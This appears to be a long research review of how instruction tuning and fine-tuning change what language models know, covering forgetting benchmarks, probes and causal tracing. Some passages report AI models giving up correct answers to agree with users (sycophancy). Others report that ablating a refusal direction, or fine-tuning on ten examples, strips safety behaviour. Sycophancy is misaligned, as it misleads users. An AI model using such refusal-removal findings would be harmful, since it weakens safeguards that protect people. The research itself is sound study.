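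Forgetting did not consistently decrease with model size in the categories with the largest losses. In the knowledge category, the forgetting rate after instruction tuning rose from 6.8% at 3 billion parameters to 23.4% at 14 billion, and was still 15.3% at 32 billion. Extending the overall trend to commercial models would be risky because they may be far larger than any model in this study.

### A probe on which most tuned models score lower

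Instruction tuning looks worse on a different kind of test. Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, removed the question from the prompt so that its wording couldn't affect their measure of what a model knows. Their prompt lists 50 subjects, each followed by the right answer, and ends with one more subject. A short version for birth years would be "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". A model that recognizes the pattern and knows the fact should continue with 1879.

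For each fact, the test compares the probabilities that the model gives to 100 possible answers of the same type. The model counts as knowing the fact if the right answer has the highest probability, which would happen 1% of the time by guessing. The test set has 20,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 50 relations such as date of birth, composer and capital.

In 12 of 13 comparisons, the fine-tuned model scored below its base model. These are some of the results:

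| Base model | Base score | Fine-tuned version | Fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74.1% | Llama 2 Chat | 71.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.6% | Llama 2 Chat | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | Mistral Instruct | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | OpenHermes 2.5 | 75.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.2% | Nous Hermes 2 (SFT) | 83.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9% | Gemma Instruct | 51.1% |

Even the one model that improved lost some facts. Khan and colleagues also report the overlap between the facts that each pair of models got right, which was about 93% for this version of Mixtral. That implies that the fine-tuned model lost roughly 6% of the facts in the test and gained roughly 6%, while its average rose by 0.3 points. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because the overlap is an average over relations, and those on which the models did poorly count as much as the rest.

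The probe may well favor base models, since a bare list of names and dates resembles the text they learned to continue. Because the probe compares 100 fixed answers, a model doesn't lose points for chatty phrasing, but it still has to work out from the list what to supply. The two fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B score 11 points apart, so the score depends heavily on the particular training each received. That training could have affected their memory for facts, their ability to pick up the list's pattern, or both.

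To separate these, researchers would need to test the fine-tuned models in their own format too. Khalil and Mourad did this for newer models and found that the weakest ones still did poorly in the chat format. The base version of Gemma 3 12B gave the right area for 72% of places, while the tuned version did so for 37% in a chat and 32% when completing a sentence.

They also compared the base and tuned versions of the larger Gemma 3 27B on six kinds of facts, giving the tuned version a detailed prompt, worked examples and follow-up questions. The base model still did better on all six. Its lead was large for areas (0.82 against 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1) and tiny for lists of neighboring countries (0.96 against 0.95). An unfamiliar format therefore can't be the main reason for the losses in these two Gemma 3 models. It is still unclear whether format explains the losses in the older models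 that Khan and colleagues tested.

Other tests favor post-trained models. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models beat their base versions at recalling structured knowledge, a task where searching step by step helps. The many-example probe doesn't allow such a search because it measures only the probabilities of the next few tokens. The paper also quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which states that RLHF did not improve exam results and made them worse unless the developers actively worked to prevent it.

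### Training a finished assistant further

Companies often retrain a finished assistant for their own field. *CapTrack* studied this with seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on legal or medical material mixed with general examples, using SFT on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, or both in sequence. They then measured the relative change in performance on 28 benchmarks.

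After SFT on the legal material, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models, while the Qwen models remained stable. Most of the decline came from mathematics and code rather than factual questions. DPO largely preserved these scores and did much less damage overall than SFT, even when the researchers matched the amount of data and the training settings.

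Harmon and colleagues found gains in mathematics instead, but many of their comparisons begin with a base model that has not yet learned to work through a problem for a user. The models in *CapTrack* had already learned this, so training on legal documents could help them less and harm them more. Part of the loss in mathematics disappeared when DPO followed SFT. The DPO data included examples of reasoning, so the models may have regained access to a skill or partly relearned it.

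The largest changes were in behavior that ordinary knowledge tests don't measure. After training on legal data, Qwen 3 Next 80B scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. SFT made the answers of the Llama and Gemma models more than a third shorter, and both families became more likely to refuse when a prompt left out the question. Model size had no consistent effect.

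*CapTrack* defines forgetting as any harmful drift in behavior, so it measures much more than memory for facts. Its results are changes in averages, which cannot show how many individual answers a model lost and regained. A stable score for factual knowledge is therefore compatible with the kind of turnover in individual answers that the Mixtral result implies.

Adding general material to the training data did not reliably reduce forgetting. When the researchers replaced the legal mixture with a general one of the same size, some abilities declined less and others more. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models trained on mixed data forget less, but the legal mixture was already half general, so the two mixtures differed less than a purely legal one and a general one would have.

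### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

A benchmark score also depends on whether the scoring program can find the answer. Harmon and colleagues read through individual responses and found many that the program had marked wrong for other reasons than ignorance:

- Some coding models wrote a program that stored the correct answer in a variable and printed it, where the scorer expected a letter.
- When the options were numbers, models trained to reason about code would answer with the number and not with the letter beside it.
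- Qwen2.5 Math Instruct 7B often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Its forgetting rate of 21.4% was the highest of any model trained to reason from a base model.
- A blend of OpenThinker3 and the model it came from repeated words or numbers in a loop, typically without ever reaching an answer. Its measured forgetting was large in every category.

The prompt format also affected the results. When Harmon and colleagues questioned the Qwen2.5 Coder models in a chat format without examples, forgetting seemed severe. Most of it disappeared when they showed the models a few worked examples. The weights were the same in both tests, so the facts that reappeared must have been there all along.

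There are two ways to keep such failures out of the results. *CapTrack* scores format separately, by asking for answers in a fixed structure and counting how many a program can read. After SFT on legal data, the Llama models did 9.2% worse on this measure. When a multiple-choice answer is in the wrong format, a second language model judges whether it matches the correct one, so a formatting error doesn't have to count as a factual error.

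Harmon and colleagues also had a second model extract the answers. This reduced the losses for Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, the most extreme case, but didn't change the general pattern. Formatting errors therefore explain some of the worst results, but not the ordinary forgetting rates of 5–10%. They also can't explain the losses in the many-example probe, which doesn't require the model to write anything.

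A second model can find a correct answer in an unexpected part of the tuned model's output only if the tuned model wrote one. The base version of Gemma 3 12B gave the right area in at least one of several attempts for 84% of places, but the tuned version did so for only 47%. For Mistral Nemo, this share fell only from 90% to 87%, although its most frequent answer became less accurate by 5 to 8 points. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Mistral Nemo still produces the right answers but is less likely to give them most often, whereas the tuned Gemma model has largely stopped producing many of them.

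## Does post-training change only style? Evidence from inside the model

Some answers change during post-training because the model has learned a new way of responding, not because it has gained or lost a fact. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalized this observation into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here meaning post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question in the style of an encyclopedia, an exam paper or a forum argument. On this view, post-training selects the style of a helpful assistant and leaves the model's factual knowledge unchanged.

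### Two arguments from 2023

If post-training mostly teaches format, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from online forums and how-to guides, and the researchers wrote most of the others. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

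A thousand examples cannot contain the facts needed to answer 300 varied prompts, so LIMA must have learned most of them in pretraining. But the experiment shows only that light post-training can produce a good assistant. It doesn't test what heavier post-training does to those facts, and the Instruct version of Olmo 3 was trained on roughly 4,500 times as much SFT text as LIMA. The crowd workers also chose the answer they preferred, without necessarily checking whether it was true.

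Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing the tokens that base and post-trained models choose. They had a post-trained model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the post-trained model's token. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, across 1,000 prompts, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and were more common near the start of an answer.

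This method can miss a factual change because the base model predicts each token from the post-trained model's preceding words. Suppose the post-trained model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large city on the coast of New South Wales". The base model would predict a different token at "Sydney" but could then match every token that follows, since the rest of the sentence is true of Sydney. An answer can therefore have over 90% agreement and still give the wrong city.

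Lin and colleagues also tried to make base models behave like assistants without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three well-styled example answers before the user's question. With it, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or surpassed their post-trained versions on a set of 1,000 instructions. I find this the stronger of the two arguments, because the base model's weights are unchanged, so nearly every fact in the answers must come from pretraining.

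### Objections, and a version that can be measured

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that these results depend on judging chatbot-style answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B either on the LIMA examples or on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems and the math version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the LIMA version's answers in 84% of cases and the math version's in less than 1%. On multi-step factual questions, GPT-4o did choose the more accurate model. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more.

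Raghavendra and colleagues also object that fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. They collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended and fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about them. The base model's accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%. A version they had first trained to reason in steps rose from 32% to 81%, which they take as a sign that post-training prepares a model to absorb new knowledge. But the base model gained more points (57 against 49), so much of the difference was there before either model saw the news. Both models did learn new facts from SFT, so the hypothesis does not describe a limit on what fine-tuning can do, though it may describe what post-training usually does.

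*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial whatever a base model can gain when researchers adjust only its output layer, which turns the last hidden state into token probabilities. The paper reports that this was enough to make a model safe and non-toxic, but it still scored below the fully post-trained model on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

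Much of this dispute turns on what "knowledge" and "superficial" mean. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace both with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program includes everything added to the model, whether a prompt, training examples or extra weights. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs to get an upper bound on it.

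A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the accuracy of the base version of Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without such help, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The 7-billion-parameter base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best measured score, while its post-trained version gained little from anything beyond about 10,000 bits. Pretraining thus made the ability accessible, and post-training greatly reduced the added information needed to use it, though the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in the post-training data.

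Under this definition, a task may need little added information for a good score and a lot for a perfect one, which answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that adjusting only the output layer was an inefficient way to adapt a model, so that method's failure on math is weak evidence that the base model lacked the ability.

However, we can't infer much about what developers actually did from what a short program can do. Developers updated billions of weights over many steps without looking for the smallest change that would produce an assistant, and some of those updates may have affected facts unrelated to the examples.

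### Tracing a fact through the network

To find out what post-training changes internally, Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained models with causal tracing, a method that overwrites one hidden state at a time and observes what happens to the answer. They asked the models to judge statements. Each prompt contained four labeled examples, then a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and ended with "This statement is:", to which the model should reply TRUE or FALSE. The tracing takes three runs:

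1. The model reads the true statement "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. It reads the false statement about Seattle, and they record those states too.
3. It reads the false statement again, but at one token and one layer they replace the hidden state with the corresponding one from the true statement. The later layers then run as usual.

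After the third run they compute

M = log( P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) )

Suppose the model originally gives TRUE a probability of 5% and FALSE 95%, so M is −2.9. If replacing one state changes these to 80% and 20%, M rises to 1.4, so that state evidently carries information the answer depends on. Repeating this for every token and layer, and averaging over many pairs of statements, shows which states carry such information. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were at the tokens for the city and the country and at the last token of the prompt.

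Du and colleagues made these maps for seven sets of statements about cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish vocabulary and facts from the SFT data, with some of the statements on the first three topics negated. They then correlated the base model's map with those of two post-trained versions. The correlations were 0.981 to 0.998 for Meta's Instruct version and 0.979 to 0.998 for a version with SFT only. Results for Mistral 7B were similar, except in one set where the SFT model accepted most false statements and tracing could not work. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training has little influence on where a model stores its knowledge.

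The way the researchers scaled the maps somewhat inflates the correlations. They divided the range of values into 20 steps and set everything in the lower half to zero. For example, suppose two maps have 100 cells each, and the same 90 are zero in both. If the other ten cells are five 1s followed by five 0.5s in one map and the reverse in the other, the maps differ in every nonzero cell, yet their correlation is 0.78. Shared zeros alone would not produce a correlation of 0.98, so the real maps must also be similar in their nonzero cells, but individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

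The maps also probably don't show where a fact is stored. Replacing the hidden state for "Seattle" with the one for "Paris" in an early layer makes the rest of the network behave much as if the input had been "Paris". The answer changes even if the weights of a later layer store the fact that Paris is in France. The maps show the route information takes to the answer, and only indirectly the weights that supply it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes attempts to change facts by editing particular layers. The choice of layer explained some of the variation in how well the edits worked, and the tracing results explained at most another 3.2%.

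A similar map also doesn't mean that the model still recalls the same facts. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, more than a fifth of the answers changed between Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. The two results are compatible. Each map is an average over a whole set of statements, so losing a few facts would hardly change it. The statements are also short, simple and selected to fit a fixed pattern of tokens, such as a country name that is one token long. And judging a statement tests only recognition, which can remain after recall fails.

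### Moving hidden states between models

The map could stay the same even if post-training changed what the hidden states at each point contain, so Du and colleagues repeated the tracing across models. They took hidden states from the base model as it read the true statement and put them into the post-trained model as it read the false one. This almost always moved the answer toward TRUE. Moving states from the post-trained model into the base model often failed to do this.

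This asymmetry makes sense because the post-trained model starts as an exact copy of the base model. Its later layers can initially use the base model's hidden states, and further training need not destroy that ability. The base model's later layers, however, have never trained on the states that post-training produces. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones beside them. They show these results as heat maps, without a success rate. A failed transfer also doesn't show whether the new representations hold new facts or the old facts in a form better suited to responding to instructions.

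A larger experiment supports the idea that earlier and later layers change together. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou (2026) studied five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. At the first token on which a pair disagreed, Zhou replaced roughly the last 40% of the base model's layers with the tuned model's. On average, this raised the score of the tuned model's token relative to the base model's by 0.76, which roughly doubles its odds. When the earlier layers already came from the tuned model, the same replacement raised it by 2.44, which multiplies the odds by more than 11.

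The late layers of an instruction-tuned model therefore have much of their effect only on hidden states produced by its own early layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only adds style to an unchanged network. Not all training produces this dependence, though. In OpenMath2, the mathematics model, the late layers had about the same effect with either set of early layers (3.43 and 3.28).

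Laubrock provides a case where post-training changed the representation of a statement itself. Several base models had judged the negated statements, all about geography, badly despite representing their truth. Laubrock scored the answers on a scale where 0 means no separation between true and false, negative values mean the wrong order and 4.54 is perfect. SFT improved OLMo 2 7B from 0.80 to 3.36, and Apertus 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from −0.88 to 4.54. The probes had been perfect before SFT, so the models did not improve by learning geography.

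Laubrock then moved hidden states from the SFT versions into the base models, the direction that often failed for Du and colleagues. In OLMo 2, moving only the states of the statement's own tokens, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's later layers could use the new states. In Apertus, the same transfer achieved at most 23%, and most of the improvement arose at the tokens after the statement. Nearly the same change in behavior thus arose in different parts of the prompt in the two models, and in OLMo 2 the statement's tokens carried different content after SFT than before.

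Post-training can also make a model's judgment worse. Laubrock asked six families of models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. After post-training, their answers separated the two kinds of text less well, by an average of 0.34 on a similar scale. In Apertus, replacing the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers with those from the SFT version removed its modest ability to tell human from AI texts in one set. So a change in how a model answers need not be in its last layers, and it can affect much more than tone.

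### The truthfulness direction and the refusal direction

Du and colleagues also examined two directions in the space of hidden states. The first is the truthfulness direction, which their probe uses to distinguish true statements from false ones. They computed it separately for the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the three were very similar. A probe built from the base model also worked on the Instruct model. It classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe, and the two probes' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points on five other sets of statements.

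To test whether the models use this direction in their answers, the researchers added it to the hidden states or subtracted it from them, and checked whether the answers flipped between TRUE and FALSE. They scored the effect on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. For cities, the base model's direction scored 0.90 in the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.88.

To find a direction for refusal, they subtracted the average hidden state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. Removing this direction from the hidden states as the model processed harmful requests should make it comply. Adding it as the model processed harmless requests should make it refuse. The table shows how often the Instruct model refused in tests with 100 requests of each kind.

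| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction pointed a very different way from the other two and had almost no effect, although adding it to the SFT model did make that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Post-training changed how these models produce refusals far more than it changed how they represent the truth of a simple statement.

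The refusal direction also depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary SFT, SFT on written-out reasoning about safety, and a preference method called ORPO. Each method produced a different refusal direction, and all three differed from the base model's. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from SFT on reasoning.

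The contrast probably arises because pretraining gives a model many examples of true and false statements but few of an assistant declining requests. A new refusal direction does not show that the model has lost the ability to comply. Removing that single direction from the Instruct model ended nearly all refusals, so the ability to comply had survived, as had the toxic features that a model learned to bypass through DPO.

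The stability of the truthfulness direction does not fully generalize to negated statements or different prompts. Du and colleagues tested it on plain statements but not on a separate set of negated ones. When Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones, it ranked false ones above true ones in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. The direction apparently reflected whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, a probe trained in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to judge correctness produced a direction that, in the early and middle layers, had little in common with the one found without the instruction.

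Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a larger change when a model gives up its answer to please a user. They asked science and math questions, first without any context and then with an invented user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to the user's choice. They then tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could pick out these cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Post-training had moved the models' internal representation of this kind of falsehood further from that of the others, even in the 70-billion-parameter model, which is almost nine times the size of those that Du and colleagues traced.

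*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) links sycophancy to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Post-training left the heads that retrieve the answer to a question almost unchanged, but it strengthened a group of earlier heads that carry the user's stated opinion. The effect of that group grew by roughly a third. The effect of its ten strongest heads more than doubled, though the researchers chose those ten for their strength after post-training. A tuned model could therefore retrieve "Canberra" as the capital of Australia as well as its base model does and still agree with a user who insists it is Sydney.

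## Loss of access: known facts that become hard to recall

Fine-tuning can also make a model fail a plain question that it used to answer, even without a user pressing it to agree. If the model has only lost access to the fact, it recalls the fact less often but still recognizes the right answer among alternatives, and recall returns without retraining on that fact. The return of recall is the strongest sign that the model had only lost access. Recognition alone is weaker evidence, because Davidson and colleagues found that it outlasts recall even when the model is losing the fact itself.

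*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much of this pattern after training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. The training answers gave the correct option and an explanation. The table compares the base model with the tuned model and with a version trained using the paper's remedy, RAD.

| Test | Format | Base | After SFT | After SFT with RAD |
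|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | multiple choice | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | multiple choice | 71.5% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| MMLU, other subjects | multiple choice | 64.8% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | open question | 65.0% | 44.0% | 51.6% |
| PopQA, often obscure subjects | open question | 19.3% | 11.6% | 15.2% |

These tests cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also rewrote a subset of the TriviaQA questions as multiple choice. On the same facts, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8% on the open-ended versions but barely changed on the multiple-choice ones.

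However, the scoring exaggerates the loss. TriviaQA's exact-match score accepts only a short answer that matches one on its list. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the base model got right and the tuned model got wrong, and in 77.3% of them the tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong form. In one example, the model began with the right answer and then added an explanation. A model that does this has recalled the fact, so many of these failures were not losses of access. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90.0% of the 300 answers.

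RAD, short for recall-anchored distillation, adds Wikipedia excerpts to the medical training and uses a penalty to keep the model's next-token probabilities on them close to those of the base model. Chen and colleagues removed any excerpt that contained a test question or answer. On TriviaQA, RAD avoided about a third of the loss in the Llama model but almost none of it in Qwen2.5 7B (23.7%, against 23.3% with plain SFT and 33.0% before training). Ordinary next-token training on the same excerpts made the Llama model worse, at 32.9%, so RAD's benefit did not come from the additional general text. The effect of the four examples is better evidence that the facts survived, because RAD prevents a loss rather than reversing one.

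### Mistaking one task for another

A few examples can have such a large effect because a bare question leaves open what kind of text should follow. It might come from a quiz, an exam with options or a textbook. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), whose work Chen and colleagues build on, argue that fine-tuning shifts a model's implicit inference about its task toward the tasks in the fine-tuning data. One can write the idea as

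P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) · P(answer | task, prompt)

where the sum runs over the tasks that the prompt might belong to. Suppose a base model treats a trivia question as a quiz 90% of the time, gets 80% of quiz questions right, and never gives a usable answer otherwise. Its accuracy is 72%. If training on medical exams lowers the 90% to 50%, accuracy falls to 40%, although the model is as good at quizzes as before. Examples of quiz answers in the prompt raise the first probability again.

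Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) named this kind of loss in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* and tested it on facts they controlled. They pretrained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, and it learned to do so almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it again on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10% within 150 steps.

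To test whether the model still held the old facts, the researchers took copies of it from many points in training, briefly retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. This retraining could not teach the model the test answers, because one invented person's birthday cannot be worked out from another's. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for those from the end of training. The model had therefore kept almost all the facts but had stopped using them to answer questions. It may have lost the remaining 4% by the end of training.

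During those first 150 steps, the weights changed along nearly the same directions as when the model had learned to answer questions, which also suggests that the new training was undoing that earlier learning. Later changes were in other directions, especially in the lowest layers. When Zheng and colleagues froze those layers, the model's accuracy on the old questions was 44% instead of 11%. Mixing a fifth of the old questions into the new training raised it to 77%, but developers who retrain someone else's model often don't have its old data.

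Trained behavior can disappear and return after training on only a few examples. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that presented it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

### A collapse that partly reverses itself

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain their model to recover its answers. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, a model recovered some forgotten facts while training only on new ones.

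The main experiment used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It learned about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. The researchers split the possible hometowns, employers and other answers into two halves, and gave one half to each group. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. Its recall of the facts about group A went through three phases:

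1. **Collapse.** Recall fell to 12% before the model had learned most of the new facts.
2. **Recovery.** As the model learned the new facts, recall of A partly returned, although no one from A appeared in the training text.
3. **Erosion.** Recall then declined slowly and did not come back.

At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts. If someone in A came from Boston, the model still ranked "Boston" above the other cities in that half, but below cities that belonged to B and the new people.

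The paper explains the collapse with a simplified memory, in which each fact has a key (the pattern that retrieves it):

key = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

All facts share μ, which represents what their questions have in common, such as the wording "The hometown of … is". The part e belongs to a single fact, and α sets how much the keys overlap. A training step on the new facts also moves the hidden state of every old fact, by roughly

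−α · (average error over the new facts)

Early in training, the model spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers, but every correct new answer lies in B's half. The errors therefore push in the same direction and add up. All the old hidden states shift together toward B's half, which hides the answers for A without changing their order. This shift is fast because the common part of the errors enters every hidden state with a weight of 0.5 in the paper's simulations (α = 0.5, 128 new facts), while the error of a single new fact enters its own state with a weight of 1/128.

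Recovery depends on a normalization layer, a standard component that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the shared part grows, it leaves less of that length for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps at first, because the distinguishing parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, this shift hinders them, and further training reverses it for old and new facts alike. Without normalization, the simplified memory never recovered.

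Training also changes each old fact separately, depending on which new keys resemble its own. These changes are small, but nothing reverses them, and they cause the slow erosion. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from the transformer's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the erosion remained. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) likewise separates a fast change in behavior from a slow drift of representations.

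The collapse happens only when the new answers are concentrated in one region. When the researchers drew them from both halves, the errors largely cancelled out, and recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily from the start. So a sudden, large drop may be easier to reverse than a gradual one.

### The same test in a pretrained model

A pretrained model has not learned its facts in such tidy groups, so the researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B. They tracked 422 real facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. The new facts were either about invented people, with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, or about real products and their manufacturers. At intervals, the researchers removed the largest direction from each weight update and tested the edited model.

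| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, edited model | New facts recalled | New facts, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, as in the small transformer, but with real products it kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. The paper's explanation is that a product hints at its maker (a car probably comes from a carmaker), so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't reverse it. Most real training material has similar regularities, so developers probably can't count on lost facts returning on their own. The edit brought back most of the old facts in the real-product case too.

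The edit also made the model lose many of the new facts, but it seems to do more than undo part of the training. The edited model recalled 66% of the new product facts and 79% of the old facts. When the unedited model had learned the same share of product facts during training, it recalled 72% of the old ones. The advantage is modest, and it comes from a single model with 1 billion parameters.

Before the collapse, recall of the old facts rose to about 93%. The base model had missed 54 of them, but in 47 of those cases it already ranked the right answer above every other possible answer, and only a continuation that wasn't an answer ranked higher. Every fact the model gained during the rise was one of these 47. This fits Harmon and colleagues' explanation of backward transfer as better use of existing knowledge.

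O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for traces of forgotten facts in the model's probabilities. They taught Qwen3 4B twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. After the last fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen when each fact had been taught by repeating one statement in two formats, compared with 46% when each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

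In 54 cases under the repetitive method, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned. The log probability it assigned to a plain statement of the fact had risen when it learned the fact, and typically 69% of that rise remained. This is weaker evidence of retention than a correct completion in the encoding test, because later lessons in the same style could also make such statements more likely.

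O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more. Its recall of the first fact depended mainly on how they taught the later ones. It correctly answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact if the later lessons were repetitive and 44–48% if they were varied. Using varied examples to teach the first fact made no clear difference. Repetitive training can evidently block access to facts it doesn't cover.

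### Why new facts cause errors about old ones

Post-training data often contains facts that the base model doesn't know, since people or other models wrote the example answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model learns such facts. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) Before training PaLM 2-S, a Google model, they asked it about each fact 170 times, using ten sets of worked examples. A fact counted as highly known if the model's most probable answer was right with every set, and as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

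They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on others. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped before it had learned most of them. After that, accuracy fell in proportion to the number it had learned. The fitted relationship, in percentage points, was

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

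If half the examples are unknown to the model, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. With such a mixture, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. When the model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known facts fell much further, from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% at the end of training.

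Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. In support of this, they found that training it on the locations of unfamiliar places also led to more errors about who founded companies. Training the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer stopped the decline. It then answered fewer than 60% of the test questions, but however long it trained, it got 61.8% of those right.

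In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reinterpret these errors as forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

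Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from a habit of guessing, a shortage of storage, or interference between similar facts. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the model's score on real locations fell by 39 points after it learned the name-like places, but by at most 4 after it learned the codes. Guessing should do similar damage whatever the new facts are about, while a shortage of storage should matter more as their number grows. Since the model learned both kinds completely, neither explains the difference well.

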